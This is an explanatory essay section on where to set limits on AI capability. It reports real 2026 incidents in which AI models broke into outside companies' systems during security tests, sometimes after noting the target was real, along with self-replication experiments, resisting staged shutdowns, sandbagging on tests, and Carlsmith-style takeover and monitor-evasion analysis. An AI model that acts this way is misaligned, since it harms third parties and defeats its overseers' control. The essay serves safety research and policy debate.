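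How much people relax depends partly on the mistakes they see. Frequent, visible errors can limit over-reliance, and may explain why the novices in the laboratory trial lost confidence in AI. Users of a system that fails once in a thousand actions see few errors before a serious one.

Companies seem to be delegating faster than they are adding supervision. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of firms that already use AI, in which nearly a quarter said they were using agents at least moderately, but only one in five had a mature way of governing autonomous ones. The survey doesn't measure how carefully anyone reads an agent's work, and staff can ignore a good governance policy. But it suggests that in many firms the number of delegated actions will grow before anyone has decided who checks them.

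### Erratic errors and systematic ones

The kind of error matters as well as the number. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether highly capable systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving incoherently. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the systematic part of a model's error, as when it picks the same wrong answer every time. Variance is the part that comes from its answers changing between attempts. The paper's main measure, "error-incoherence", is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, when the mistakes are entirely consistent, to 1, when they are entirely erratic.

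To measure this, the team usually put each question to a model at least 30 times. The questions came from tests of science and general knowledge, real programming tasks, and a set designed to reveal unsafe attitudes. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of several sizes, up to 32 billion parameters. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the erratic share of its errors. This is partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also held when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though the two groups were about equally accurate.

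The effect of size was more mixed. Larger Qwen3 models did better on questions of every difficulty. Their remaining errors were more systematic on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the latter trend noisy. The team also trained small models to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, they learned the right target faster than they learned to reach it reliably.

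The erratic share of a model's error can rise with scale while the amount of erratic error falls. In a hypothetical example, a small model has a total error of 0.40, with 0.10 from variance, so its erratic share is 25 percent. A larger model has a total error of 0.10, with 0.06 from variance, so its erratic share is 60 percent even though its variance is lower. The paper therefore gives evidence about the kind of mistakes that remain, but no reason to think that scale makes models less reliable at a given task.

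Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it steadily pursues a bad goal. This has an advantage under an accident limit, because independent failures add up to a predictable loss. The strong system above takes a million actions a year and has a failure rate of 0.1 percent. If its failures are erratic and independent, about 1,000 occur every year, give or take a few dozen, and the owners can budget for the $1 million loss. If the system instead has one systematic flaw, with a 0.1 percent chance each year of being triggered and spoiling every action, the expected loss is the same, but it comes from a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion. Anyone who counts only severe harm as dangerous should worry far more about the second case.

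Erratic errors are also easier to average away. Combining several of o4-mini's answers to the same question reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. This method works on an exam but much less well for an agent acting in the world, because the agent can't repeat an action such as a payment many times and average the results.

These experiments are limited evidence about late 2026, because the models date from 2025 and the tasks had clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues warn that where developers have specified the wrong objective, systematic error may come to dominate as other errors shrink. *Concrete Problems* originally listed a wrong objective as one of the causes of accidents, and making a model more competent does not remove it.

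### Test errors that let models into real companies

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests.

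In the incident that Anthropic considers the most serious, Claude Opus 4.7 accessed several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, harmful code from Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 outside systems, including one at a security firm that the model had not targeted. The third involved an unreleased research model.

Other developers had the same problem. Pardesi, Sultan and Dey reported for Reuters in August that a Meta model had hacked a company during one of Irregular's tests. Irregular blamed the fault Anthropic had already disclosed and said the model had done nothing sophisticated. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test by Irregular in May. Gemini had treated those systems as part of the exercise, according to Business Standard's *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

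Leaving a network connection open is an ordinary mistake, and it would have gone unnoticed and done no harm if the models had been unable to break into anything. Making it harmful took fairly modest capability. Anthropic says its models used basic techniques and found no complex flaws. Six runs in 141,006 failed, or about one in 23,500. That rate would be excellent for most software, but a developer that runs this many tests can expect even very rare failures.

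Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which fits Perrow's account almost exactly. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its target, which made the exercise impossible. The model then tried eight times to end the exercise. A second configuration error prevented this (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*), so the model carried on, found a machine belonging to an outside organisation and broke into it. The faulty exit would only have wasted computing time if the network had been closed, and the model would probably have stopped before it found the outside machine if the exit had worked.

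Faulty set-ups only partly explain the incidents, however. Anthropic at first called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software around the model. But in all four runs of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model's written reasoning had at some point identified the target as real, and the attack continued. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic was blaming both its operational security and the models' behaviour. Its September assessment named two recurring faults in the models, "biased reasoning" and "recklessness".

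A test by the UK AI Security Institute supports the later view. Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately given it access to. Closing the connection would have prevented the other incidents, but it was not an option in this test.

All of these still count as accidents. Anthropic saw no evidence in the first three incidents that a model was pursuing its own goal, and a reckless driver doesn't intend to crash. But recklessness is a propensity, and training can change it. The research model, the newest of the three that Anthropic first reported on, stopped on its own once it had evidence that its target was real. Anthropic takes this as a hopeful sign but warns that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish a trend. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed in September to investigate. METR's November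 report on Anthropic is separate from that investigation and covers the company's use of AI in research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

### Whether accidents are too recoverable to set a limit

One can accept all this and still doubt that accidents should limit how capable AI systems become, because a limit strict enough to prevent every accident would rule out nearly every useful system. When records are lost, companies restore them from backups and fix the fault, which makes the next system better. Google took a similar view of the Gemini breaches. *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (Senjo M R, 2026) reports that the company had not disclosed them because the model had stopped and done no damage, and that it compared the matter to a bug bounty, in which firms reward outsiders for finding flaws.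 Jackson, who takes accidents very seriously, also grants that a run of minor ones can be a good sign, because it may mean that people are learning to use the technology.

But recovery can begin only when somebody notices the damage. The two organisations that Anthropic first reached had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic's first review missed the January incident, which stayed hidden until August, according to CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* (2026). Muncaster reports that Anthropic has since widened its search to 481 million transcripts without finding another case. Few firms that use AI agents could search on that scale.

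Jackson argues that enough accidents costing anywhere from millions to billions of dollars, all well short of a national catastrophe, could together cancel the benefits of adopting AI. The invented systems above show when this would happen. If each action is worth $2 to the owners, the weak system earns $2,000 and loses $10,000, so nobody should use it. The strong system earns $2 million and loses $1 million, which makes it easily the best of the three, even though its accidents are the most expensive. An owner who bears all the losses could reasonably accept that. The case for using it is much weaker if the losses fall on outsiders, as they did on the companies that the test models entered, none of which had agreed to take part.

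Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent's actions in the world are often irreversible, so correcting its errors afterwards may be impossible. A hospital, for example, can't take back a drug that a patient has already received. The chance of an irreversible accident grows with the number of failures. If one failure in a million causes such an accident, the middling system has a 0.005 percent chance of causing one in a given year, and the strong system has about a 0.1 percent chance.

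The argument from recovery therefore holds only for some tasks, however capable the system is. For work that people can check and reverse, such as drafting documents or sorting records with a backup, developers can increase capability and learn from mistakes. For payments, medical treatment or the control of a power grid, the limit has to come earlier. That limit can apply to what people delegate to the system rather than to its capability, provided it holds in practice. In the 2026 tests, the developers wrongly thought they had confined their models to fictional companies.

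## Danger as the ability to act and replicate without human control

The models in those tests ran on computers that their developers controlled, so the developers could stop them once they noticed the problem. Some researchers think AI becomes dangerous when its developers can no longer stop it. They test for autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), the ability on which the autonomous-action notion of danger is based. A system that can keep itself and its copies running on its own might only sell proofreading online to pay for its servers. On this view, it is still past the limit because nobody could simply switch it off.

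### The four abilities, and why they might mark a limit

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023), a paper from METR, divides autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) into four abilities. The system can make money, honestly or through crime. It can turn money or other resources into computing power. It can improve itself and install itself on new machines, copying both its weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and its scaffolding (the software that lets the model use tools). It can also detect when a strategy is failing and try another.

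A system can count as dangerous under this definition even if it can't escape from its developer. Kinniment and colleagues left out the ability to escape because somebody might leak or steal the weights, and the limit should still hold in that case.

They chose ARA mainly because it makes the risk much harder to bound. A developer can restrict how long a model runs on its own servers, how many copies run at once and which tools they use. None of these restrictions apply to copies running elsewhere, so an estimate of the risk has to cover what thousands or millions of copies might do over several years. The copies might train more capable successors or get better at designing biological weapons. Even crude crimes such as blackmail could do great damage on that scale.

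*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that no authority could enforce a shutdown on every computer the copies had reached. The organisation that first deployed the agent might believe it had retired the system, while other people could still trace the copies' actions to that organisation.

ARA is also easier to test than takeover. A tester can ask a model to set up a server and then check whether the server works. Testers can't stage a real takeover, and a small simulation may reveal little about one.

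The idea soon reached international politics. In March 2024, 24 experts signed a statement in Beijing on "red lines" that AI should not cross. According to *AI Safety in China #13*, they included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of computing's Turing Award. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), states that an AI system must not be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

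The Beijing red line is much stricter than an ARA limit. A system that can copy itself but can't earn money crosses the red line, yet is still far short of ARA. The red line also covers what a system is able to do, so even a system that always obeys can cross it. The statement's red line on power-seeking instead covers the actions a system takes.

### From failed errands to the first claimed crossing

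Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave each the same 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a computer's files, and one of the hardest was to obtain a student's login details with a fake email. (The student had agreed to take part, and the testers intercepted the emails.) When an agent refused a task, a human overseer edited out the refusal, because the researchers were testing ability rather than willingness.

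The researchers chose tasks they thought were easier than ARA, so a system capable of ARA should pass most of them. A system that passes them all may still be incapable of ARA.

The agents completed 9 of their 48 attempts, all on simple tasks such as looking up an election result. In the fake-email task, one agent researched the wrong person, built an unconvincing login page and got stuck trying to put it online. Another agent, told to make sure that its own software would always restart after a crash, issued a command that would have shut that software down. The team concluded that these agents were far from ARA but would not say the same of the next generation, because better scaffolding or further training might make agents much more capable.

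A year later, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two models had already crossed this line. Both were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights. The researchers gave each model control of a computer and told it to start a working copy of itself on the same machine. The copy had to run separately and keep running afterwards. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 succeeded in nine trials out of ten and Meta's Llama 3.1 in five.

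In a further test, researchers added code that detected a shutdown signal and instructed the model to replicate first. The model copied itself just before the shutdown, and the copy survived. This is evidence that the model can copy itself, but hardly any evidence that it wishes to survive.

The claim that these models crossed a line is reasonable under the Beijing wording, because they could copy themselves without human assistance. It is much weaker as a claim about ARA, because the researchers had supplied a suitable computer with the model's files already on it, and nobody was trying to stop the copying. The models did have to work around some obstacles, but they didn't have to earn money or find a machine.

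The group's follow-up paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), points out that METR had tested separate parts of the process, not the whole. This is a fair point, since agents might fail METR's tasks and still be able to copy themselves. The follow-up also quotes Anthropic's definition of ARA, which includes surviving "in the absence of human intervention to stop the model". OpenAI's definition includes the ability to resist shutdown, so a system that survives only while nobody interferes could meet Anthropic's definition but not OpenAI's.

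### Progress on the parts

The UK AI Security Institute tests the parts of replication with RepliBench, a set of 20 kinds of task. The tasks cover obtaining model weights and computing power, installing a model on new computers, and keeping access to those computers. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 kinds. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models had passed 60 percent by summer 2025.

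The Institute nevertheless thought that models were unlikely to replicate under real conditions. The models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new computers and stay there. Yet in the earlier result, weaker models installed copies of themselves nine times out of ten, most likely because a prepared machine removes most of the difficulty.

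High scores on separate tasks can also overstate the chance of completing them all. Suppose replication takes four steps and a model succeeds at each 60 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes all four in about 13 percent of attempts. A real agent might do better by retrying a failed step, or worse if a failed attempt alerts someone. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate in the real world.

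### Breaking in and copying in a single run

By May 2026, researchers had combined several of these steps. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave agents a single instruction to break into a second computer and install a complete working model there. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B copied itself in 19 percent of runs and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B in 33 percent.

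Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of runs, compared with 6 percent for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33 percent, and the earlier GPT-5 in none. These models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead of copying themselves. Counting refusals as failures lowers GPT-5.4's rate from 33 to 15 percent and Qwen3.5-122B's from 19 to 7 percent.

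The team also showed that a copy could make further copies. Given one prompt and no further human help, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, before the researchers stopped it.

This goes well beyond copying files on one prepared machine, but the targets were easy. The researchers built each one with a single simple weakness and without a real company's usual defences. They also told the agent which computer to attack and made sure that computer had chips powerful enough to run the model.

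### Making copies and surviving opposition

None of these tests covers the whole of ARA, and they leave out different parts.

| Test | Making money | Getting computing power | Running a copy | Surviving opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues | Related tasks, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet | Testers supplied an account | Installing a small open model | Not tested |
| Pan and colleagues | Not tested | Testers supplied the machine | Yes | One staged shutdown, with an instruction to copy first |
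| RepliBench | Simplified tasks | Simplified tasks | Simplified tasks | Simplified tasks on keeping access |
| Air and colleagues | Not tested | Agent broke into an undefended machine | Yes | Not tested |

The last column matters most for the claim that nobody could switch such a system off. Let *n* be the average number of working copies that each copy makes before somebody shuts it down:

*n* = attempts before shutdown × chance that an attempt succeeds.

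The population grows if *n* stays above 1 and dies out if it stays below 1. Suppose defenders find each copy after it has made five attempts to replicate. With a success rate of 6 percent, *n* is 0.3 and the copies soon disappear. With a rate of 33 percent, *n* is 1.65, and one copy becomes about 150 after ten generations. If the defenders instead find each copy after two attempts, *n* falls to 0.66 and the population dies out. So a system that replicates well in a laboratory may still fail to sustain itself if defenders find its copies quickly enough.

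Real defenders may be slow. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, and report that one replication took 30 to 60 minutes. In ten days, a copy could make 240 one-hour attempts, so a success rate of 1 percent would give an *n* of 2.4. But the copy would need 240 suitable machines to attack, and few servers on the internet have the necessary chips. Air and colleagues think finding machines it can both reach and break into is probably the main obstacle.

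On this evidence, models had crossed the Beijing red line by the end of 2024, at least on a literal reading. As of May 2026, nobody had shown that a model could sustain itself against people trying to stop it. The rapid improvement on weak targets is some reason to expect this to change, but it isn't enough to predict when.

The tests also provide little evidence about whether a model would try to replicate. The UK AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests, but other researchers have provoked attempts. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which more than half of the models tried to replicate when their work put them under pressure and they had access to a cluster of computers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a similar test, in which an automated process keeps shutting down the services that an agent has to maintain. A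 model in such a setting may replicate only to finish its task. That is somewhat reassuring about its motives, but the extra copies would be just as hard to remove.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI demoted ARA

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, made early signs of ARA one of the triggers for its stricter Level 3 protections. In October 2024, the company replaced this threshold with a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its preparations, but would no longer automatically apply the stricter protections. A critic in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* complained that the company had not explained the change.

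The rewrite also changed how the policy dealt with escape. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* notes that the old version aimed at "containment", which meant preventing a model from copying itself out of the company as well as preventing outsiders from stealing it. The new version dealt only with security. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic dropped ARA from its thresholds altogether in February 2026.

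Anthropic's policy of July 2026 has four thresholds, two for chemical and biological weapons and one for automated research. The fourth covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly make a later catastrophe much more likely through sabotage. Anthropic expects this danger to appear first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors. Such a model might be unable to survive on the open internet. Anthropic's concern about autonomy seems to have shifted from copies that nobody controls to systems that people trust too much.

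OpenAI's original framework listed self-replication with minimal human instruction as a critical risk, according to Pan and colleagues. In April 2025, the company split its old "model autonomy" category into three. It kept self-improvement among the dangers it tracks most closely, and moved ARA and the ability to carry out long tasks without direction to a list of "research categories". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes these as areas that could pose severe risks but don't yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. OpenAI said this was because its accounts of how they would lead to harm were not mature enough.

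In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi strongly disagreed and pointed out that RepliBench had appeared the same week with evidence that models were getting close. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* was more favourable and welcomed the addition of the research categories.

OpenAI's definition may matter more than its stated reason. OpenAI counts ARA only if the system can cause severe harm this way without using abilities that the company already tracks. A model that spread by expert hacking would fall under the cyber threshold instead. This avoids counting the same danger twice, but it may leave a gap. A model could hack too poorly to reach the cyber threshold but well enough to spread among badly defended machines like those in the 2026 experiment, and each break-in would look too minor to matter on its own.

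### Whether ARA is a good stand-in for greater dangers

In an online debate among AI safety researchers, some critics argue that autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) is too low a bar for calling an AI dangerous. Renting a server is ordinary work, they say, while the more plausible routes to catastrophe require hacking at least as well as human experts. Rogue copies would also have to improve as fast as the leading developers' systems with far less computing power. The more they did to catch up, the easier they would be to find and shut down.

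The 2026 experiment partly supports the critics. The models that copied themselves needed only one or two powerful chips, while the most capable systems may need specialised equipment and far more hardware. The systems that can spread most easily are therefore likely to be well behind the frontier. But small models are improving quickly, so they may not stay harmless even if they remain behind the frontier.

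Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepts that autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) is not a very convincing threat on its own, but defends it as a test for whether a system's danger is limited. He argues that a system that can't manage ARA probably can't do much direct harm by itself, so ruling out ARA mostly rules out that kind of danger. Once a system can manage ARA, even moderate skill at self-improvement would look frightening, and developers would find that skill hard to rule out because a system could improve itself in so many ways. Greenblatt also thinks ARA takes the skill of a decent software engineer, a higher bar than the critics had first suggested, and his main opponent conceded the point.

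Greenblatt also worries that rogue systems could undermine a slowdown. If governments and companies agreed to pause because AI looked too dangerous, rogue systems could keep developing AI and might overtake them. Governments can trace the employees a human project needs, but a rogue system would do its own skilled work. He guesses that quite powerful systems at large would make a serious slowdown about 20 percent less likely to work.

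The critics reply that a world able to agree on such a slowdown could also agree to deny rogue systems computing power. Greenblatt thinks this would reduce the risk without removing it. Another participant compared the problem to insurgencies and hacker networks, which have often survived enormous efforts to eliminate them. He did not claim that rogue systems could match a well-funded company, or that being able to survive would be enough for them to take over.

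Both sides expect rogue copies to fall behind developers working at full speed, but they disagree about what happens if the developers stop. This matters to anyone who hopes to pause within the useful-but-safe range and use AI labour for safety research, because rogue systems that kept improving would shorten the time available for that work. The critics' case is stronger for a developer with no intention of slowing down.

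Even Greenblatt's version of the argument covers only systems acting on their own outside a developer's control. He notes that a company may give its AI extensive internal access, and that a system could do serious damage with that access even if it could not keep itself running for a week elsewhere. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which involved hundreds of OpenAI's agents, showed that autonomous systems can cause serious harm without self-replication or a takeover.

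The abilities that an ARA limit forbids are also close to the ones customers pay for. A business that wants an agent to run its computer systems needs it to set up servers, install software, pay bills and recover from errors without constant help. An agent that does all this well has most of what it needs to maintain a copy of itself. Stopping before that point would mean giving up much of the value of autonomous agents, including agents that could run safety experiments overnight. A developer could instead accept the ability and rely on controls over payments, new servers and access to the weights. The limit would then depend on whether those controls worked, and a failure would be harder to correct than most because the copies might already be running elsewhere.

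## Danger as the ability to take control from humanity

Defining danger as the ability to take control from humanity places the limit later than self-copying does, at the point where an AI system could stop people from even trying to remove it. A copy on a stranger's server may be very hard to remove, but people can keep trying. A model that helps criminals or copies itself may do great harm before it reaches that point, but humanity could still recover and change course.

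### The case for a limit at takeover

After a takeover, nobody would be able to repair the damage the way a company can restore its records and fix the fault after an accident. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, thinks most of the danger comes from this inability to recover. He argues that people would find out within a hundred years which ideas for safe AI work if they could retry as often as they liked, but that they have to succeed on the "first critical try", when they first run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if its aims are wrong.

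Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) counts the disempowerment of humanity as an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. He put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent in 2021, and at more than 10 percent a year later. Spread evenly over the years to 2070, 10 percent is about 0.2 percent a year. This is about twenty times the yearly risk of a single death that the British nuclear regulator treats as unacceptable, though Carlsmith's figure is a personal judgement.

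The rest of the case for this definition is that an earlier limit would give up useful AI labour. If making superhuman AI safe took 20,000 researcher-years (an invented figure), a thousand people would need 20 years, while AI systems doing the work of 50,000 researchers would need about five months.

Carlsmith therefore recommends aiming first for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), meaning AI systems that safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building one should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence. People who couldn't build a safe superintelligence unaided might still be able to build an alignment MVP, which could then help them do it. A developer who permanently stopped at the first model able to guide a novice through making a toxin might never get that help.

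This argument is weaker against someone who would add safeguards at an earlier limit instead of stopping, since researchers could then keep using the model. It also does not settle how many deaths from weapons or accidents are worth accepting to prevent a takeover.

### The sweet spot

Carlsmith's "sweet spot" is the useful-but-safe range under this notion of danger. It has two conditions:

- Frontier AI systems are capable enough to radically improve the world's ability to make AI safe, to evaluate its risks and to hold back development when necessary, provided people can get the systems to do this work.
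- Disempowering humanity is not an option for these systems, given the countermeasures people take.

Under this definition, a system is dangerous only if it has an option for taking control from humanity that would succeed with non-trivial probability. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of taking over would still be in the sweet spot. But the definition doesn't specify what probability is non-trivial, so people could apply it to the same model and disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

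A system may lack such options because it isn't built to pursue power. According to Carlsmith, a system that pursues power usually has to make plans and stick to them, understand the world well enough to see how it could gain power, and care about outcomes far enough in the future for power to be useful. A coding assistant with ten minutes to finish a task, for example, might benefit from stolen computing power but has no time to steal it. Carlsmith thinks people can get a lot of useful work out of systems that lack one of these traits, but he expects developers to build systems that have all of them, or something close, because such systems are useful.

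Even if the sweet spot exists, it may not help. Companies might cross it too quickly to do much work there, fail to get good work out of the systems, or be unable to tell whether they are in it. If the world will tolerate only a short pause, Carlsmith sees some reason to save it for the sweet spot, when AI systems could do useful work during the pause. But earlier pauses could make later ones easier by giving governments and companies practice at coordinating. Others also have good reason to doubt a developer that promises to race towards the danger and stop at the last moment.

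### Relying on a system's motives

Carlsmith calls the range beyond the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AI systems could disempower humanity and people rely on them to choose not to. He expects that anyone who builds superintelligent agents will eventually have to rely on the agents' motives to some degree, though he doesn't think this is certain.

A system becomes a potential threat before it reaches the spicy zone. At some level of capability, it would have a real chance of taking over if nobody tried to stop it, which Carlsmith calls a "vulnerability condition". If countermeasures remove that chance and the system is useful enough, it is in the sweet spot. At a higher level of capability, countermeasures no longer suffice and people's safety depends only on the system's motives. Carlsmith calls this "vulnerability to motivations".

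How vulnerable people are at that stage is a matter of degree. Someone may have a fair chance of robbing the local chemist's and getting away with it, yet never consider it worth the risk. Carlsmith analyses an AI system's choice in the same way, and a simple formula captures the main parts. The system has reason to seize power if

*pG* + (1 − *p*)*F* − *I* > *N*.

Here *p* is the system's chance of success, *G* is the value it places on success, *F* is the value it places on failure, *I* is its reluctance to take the steps required, and *N* is the value it places on its best alternative. Suppose *G* is 100, *F* is −100, *I* is 10 and *N* is 50. The system then has reason to try only if its chance of success is above 80 percent. These motives would hold back a system with a 30 percent chance, even though it is well past the takeover limit, but not one with a 99 percent chance. If the system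 also has many routes to power, it may find one it is not reluctant to take, which reduces *I* to zero and lowers the required chance of success to 75 percent.

Carlsmith thinks writers on AI risk have focused too much on a single superintelligence that can take over easily and by many routes. Such a system can ignore the risk of failure and probably get around its own inhibitions. The situation is less dire if success is doubtful, or if a takeover requires several AI systems. Those systems would have to either turn against humans independently at around the same time or work together, which would give people a chance to intercept their messages.

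He is still uncomfortable with the spicy zone. His later essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human systems to turn down power when their drives are strange. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky that this could work, because a system can be strange and still reliable. Image classifiers, for example, make mistakes that no human would make, but may still be reliable enough for practical use. If developers ever do have to rely on such motives, he wants them to move quickly to another arrangement.

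### How countermeasures move the limit

Because the definition takes countermeasures into account, a model can be past the limit one year and within it the next. Suppose that, to take over, a model must evade its developer's monitoring, gain control of many computers and defeat the human response. If it has a 30 percent chance at each stage and the stages are independent, its overall chance is 2.7 percent. If better software security cuts its chance of controlling the computers to 5 percent, the overall chance falls to 0.45 percent. If "non-trivial" means more than 1 percent, the model is back within the limit. The real reduction may be smaller, since the stages are unlikely to be independent: a model that can fool its monitors is probably good at fooling other people too.

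AI systems in the sweet spot could do some of this hardening themselves, for example by searching for rogue systems and detecting attempts to manipulate people. That would raise the limit, so more capable systems could be used safely.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's own countermeasures. During training, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies heavily on restricting what the model can access. It trains frontier models on isolated machines without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. As a model gains wider access after training, OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. These measures are meant to prevent many harms besides takeover, but they follow the same progression from limiting what a system can do to relying on its alignment.

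OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed a limit that would also change over time. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) quotes his 30 November post, which calls for limits on how smart superintelligence can get "relative to people". These limits could rise as people become more capable and gain confidence in safety measures.

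Many of the likely countermeasures are themselves AI systems, so hardening the world against one AI system can leave people dependent on many others. Carlsmith thinks the world may well avoid a single AI that can overpower everyone, but mainly because other powerful systems would help to keep it in check. If those systems joined it, or separately stopped obeying people, the protection would disappear.

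### The view that no such range exists

Some people think hardening cannot create a range of ability in which AI is both useful and safe, because any AI able to solve alignment could also rebel. One critic raised this objection to a thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt, in which AI systems outperform the best human experts in AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other research that people can do on a computer. The critic thinks this much ability, combined with the speed and ubiquity of AI, could be enough to take over the world.

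The critic also doubts that such systems would stay ignorant of their own motives. Human instructions are full of conflicts and trade-offs, and a system that asked about every one would get nothing done. A useful system must therefore be good at reconciling competing aims, which would probably make it good at working out its own. It would also spend the equivalent of years studying what drives AI systems, so it would very likely notice where its aims differed from its developers'. Even if a sweet spot existed in principle, the critic expects it to be small and hard to reach with current tools, and expects the leading companies to overshoot it.

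Greenblatt agrees that people could not hand over all safety work to systems too weak to rebel, because systems trusted with the whole job could, almost by definition, take over. But he thinks people could get a lot of help, short of full automation, from systems that know they are misaligned but remain under control. People could use that help to align systems only slightly better than human experts, which he thinks may be much easier than aligning wildly superhuman ones. He also questions the assumption that the systems would be misaligned, and thinks it reasonably likely that they would not scheme against people, even without a major advance in alignment.

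The two also mean different things by "solving alignment." The critic means building a system that is fully committed to human values and would remain so on reflection, and thinks partial progress adds almost no safety until the problem is nearly solved. Greenblatt wants systems that reliably pursue the intended aims while people depend on them for safety research. Weaker systems could help meet this lower standard, so the range starts at a lower level of capability.

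Yudkowsky objects that weak systems can't do the work that matters most. A cautious developer may build something safe, but others will soon build something more powerful. He suggests that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. Somebody must therefore, he argues, use AI for a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else from building dangerous systems. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He doesn't advocate this, but uses it to show roughly how much power such an act would take. He thinks any system that powerful would be dangerous unless its designers had made it safe, and that no weaker act would be enough. If he is right, the lower edge for the most important work is above the upper edge.

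Carlsmith, following the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replies that many people and AI systems could each make modest improvements to security, testing and international agreements, so no single act has to be pivotal. This is a good answer if the improvements accumulate before the least careful developer catches up.

The size of the range also depends on how well people can check an untrusted system's work. One reader of Yudkowsky's argument imagined a confined AI, as capable as ten copies of the mathematician Terence Tao working for 20 years, writing an alignment textbook for human experts to verify. The plan fails if the AI can plant a flaw that the experts miss. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about research that people can check with experiments or formal proofs. He is less optimistic about conceptual work, such as deciding what goals a safe system should have, because people can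 check it only by thinking hard, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement that way. He hopes AI systems could first do large amounts of experimental research that improves the methods for checking the rest.

Carlsmith acknowledges that there may be no sweet spot, and that AI systems might become able to disempower humanity before they can radically improve safety. But he expects any system that could cause a loss of control to be able to match the best human alignment researchers, partly because a rogue system would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself.

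This expectation doesn't show that a range exists. If every system able to take over can do top-level alignment research, and the critic is right that every system able to do such research can take over, then both abilities arrive together and no range exists in which AI can do that work safely. People would have only the partial help that Greenblatt hopes to get from weaker systems. Capability is not really a single scale, so developers might also be able to build systems that are strong at research but poor at persuasion and hacking, but nobody has shown that this would work at the level of top experts.

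### Automated AI research as a stand-in

A direct test of takeover capability could settle much of this dispute, but testers can't stage a takeover. Whether one would succeed depends on the rest of the world, including other AI systems, as well as on the model. A model might also deliberately do badly on the test. Yudkowsky adds that some problems may not appear until a system has a real chance of taking over, so good behaviour in earlier tests is limited evidence of how it would behave then.

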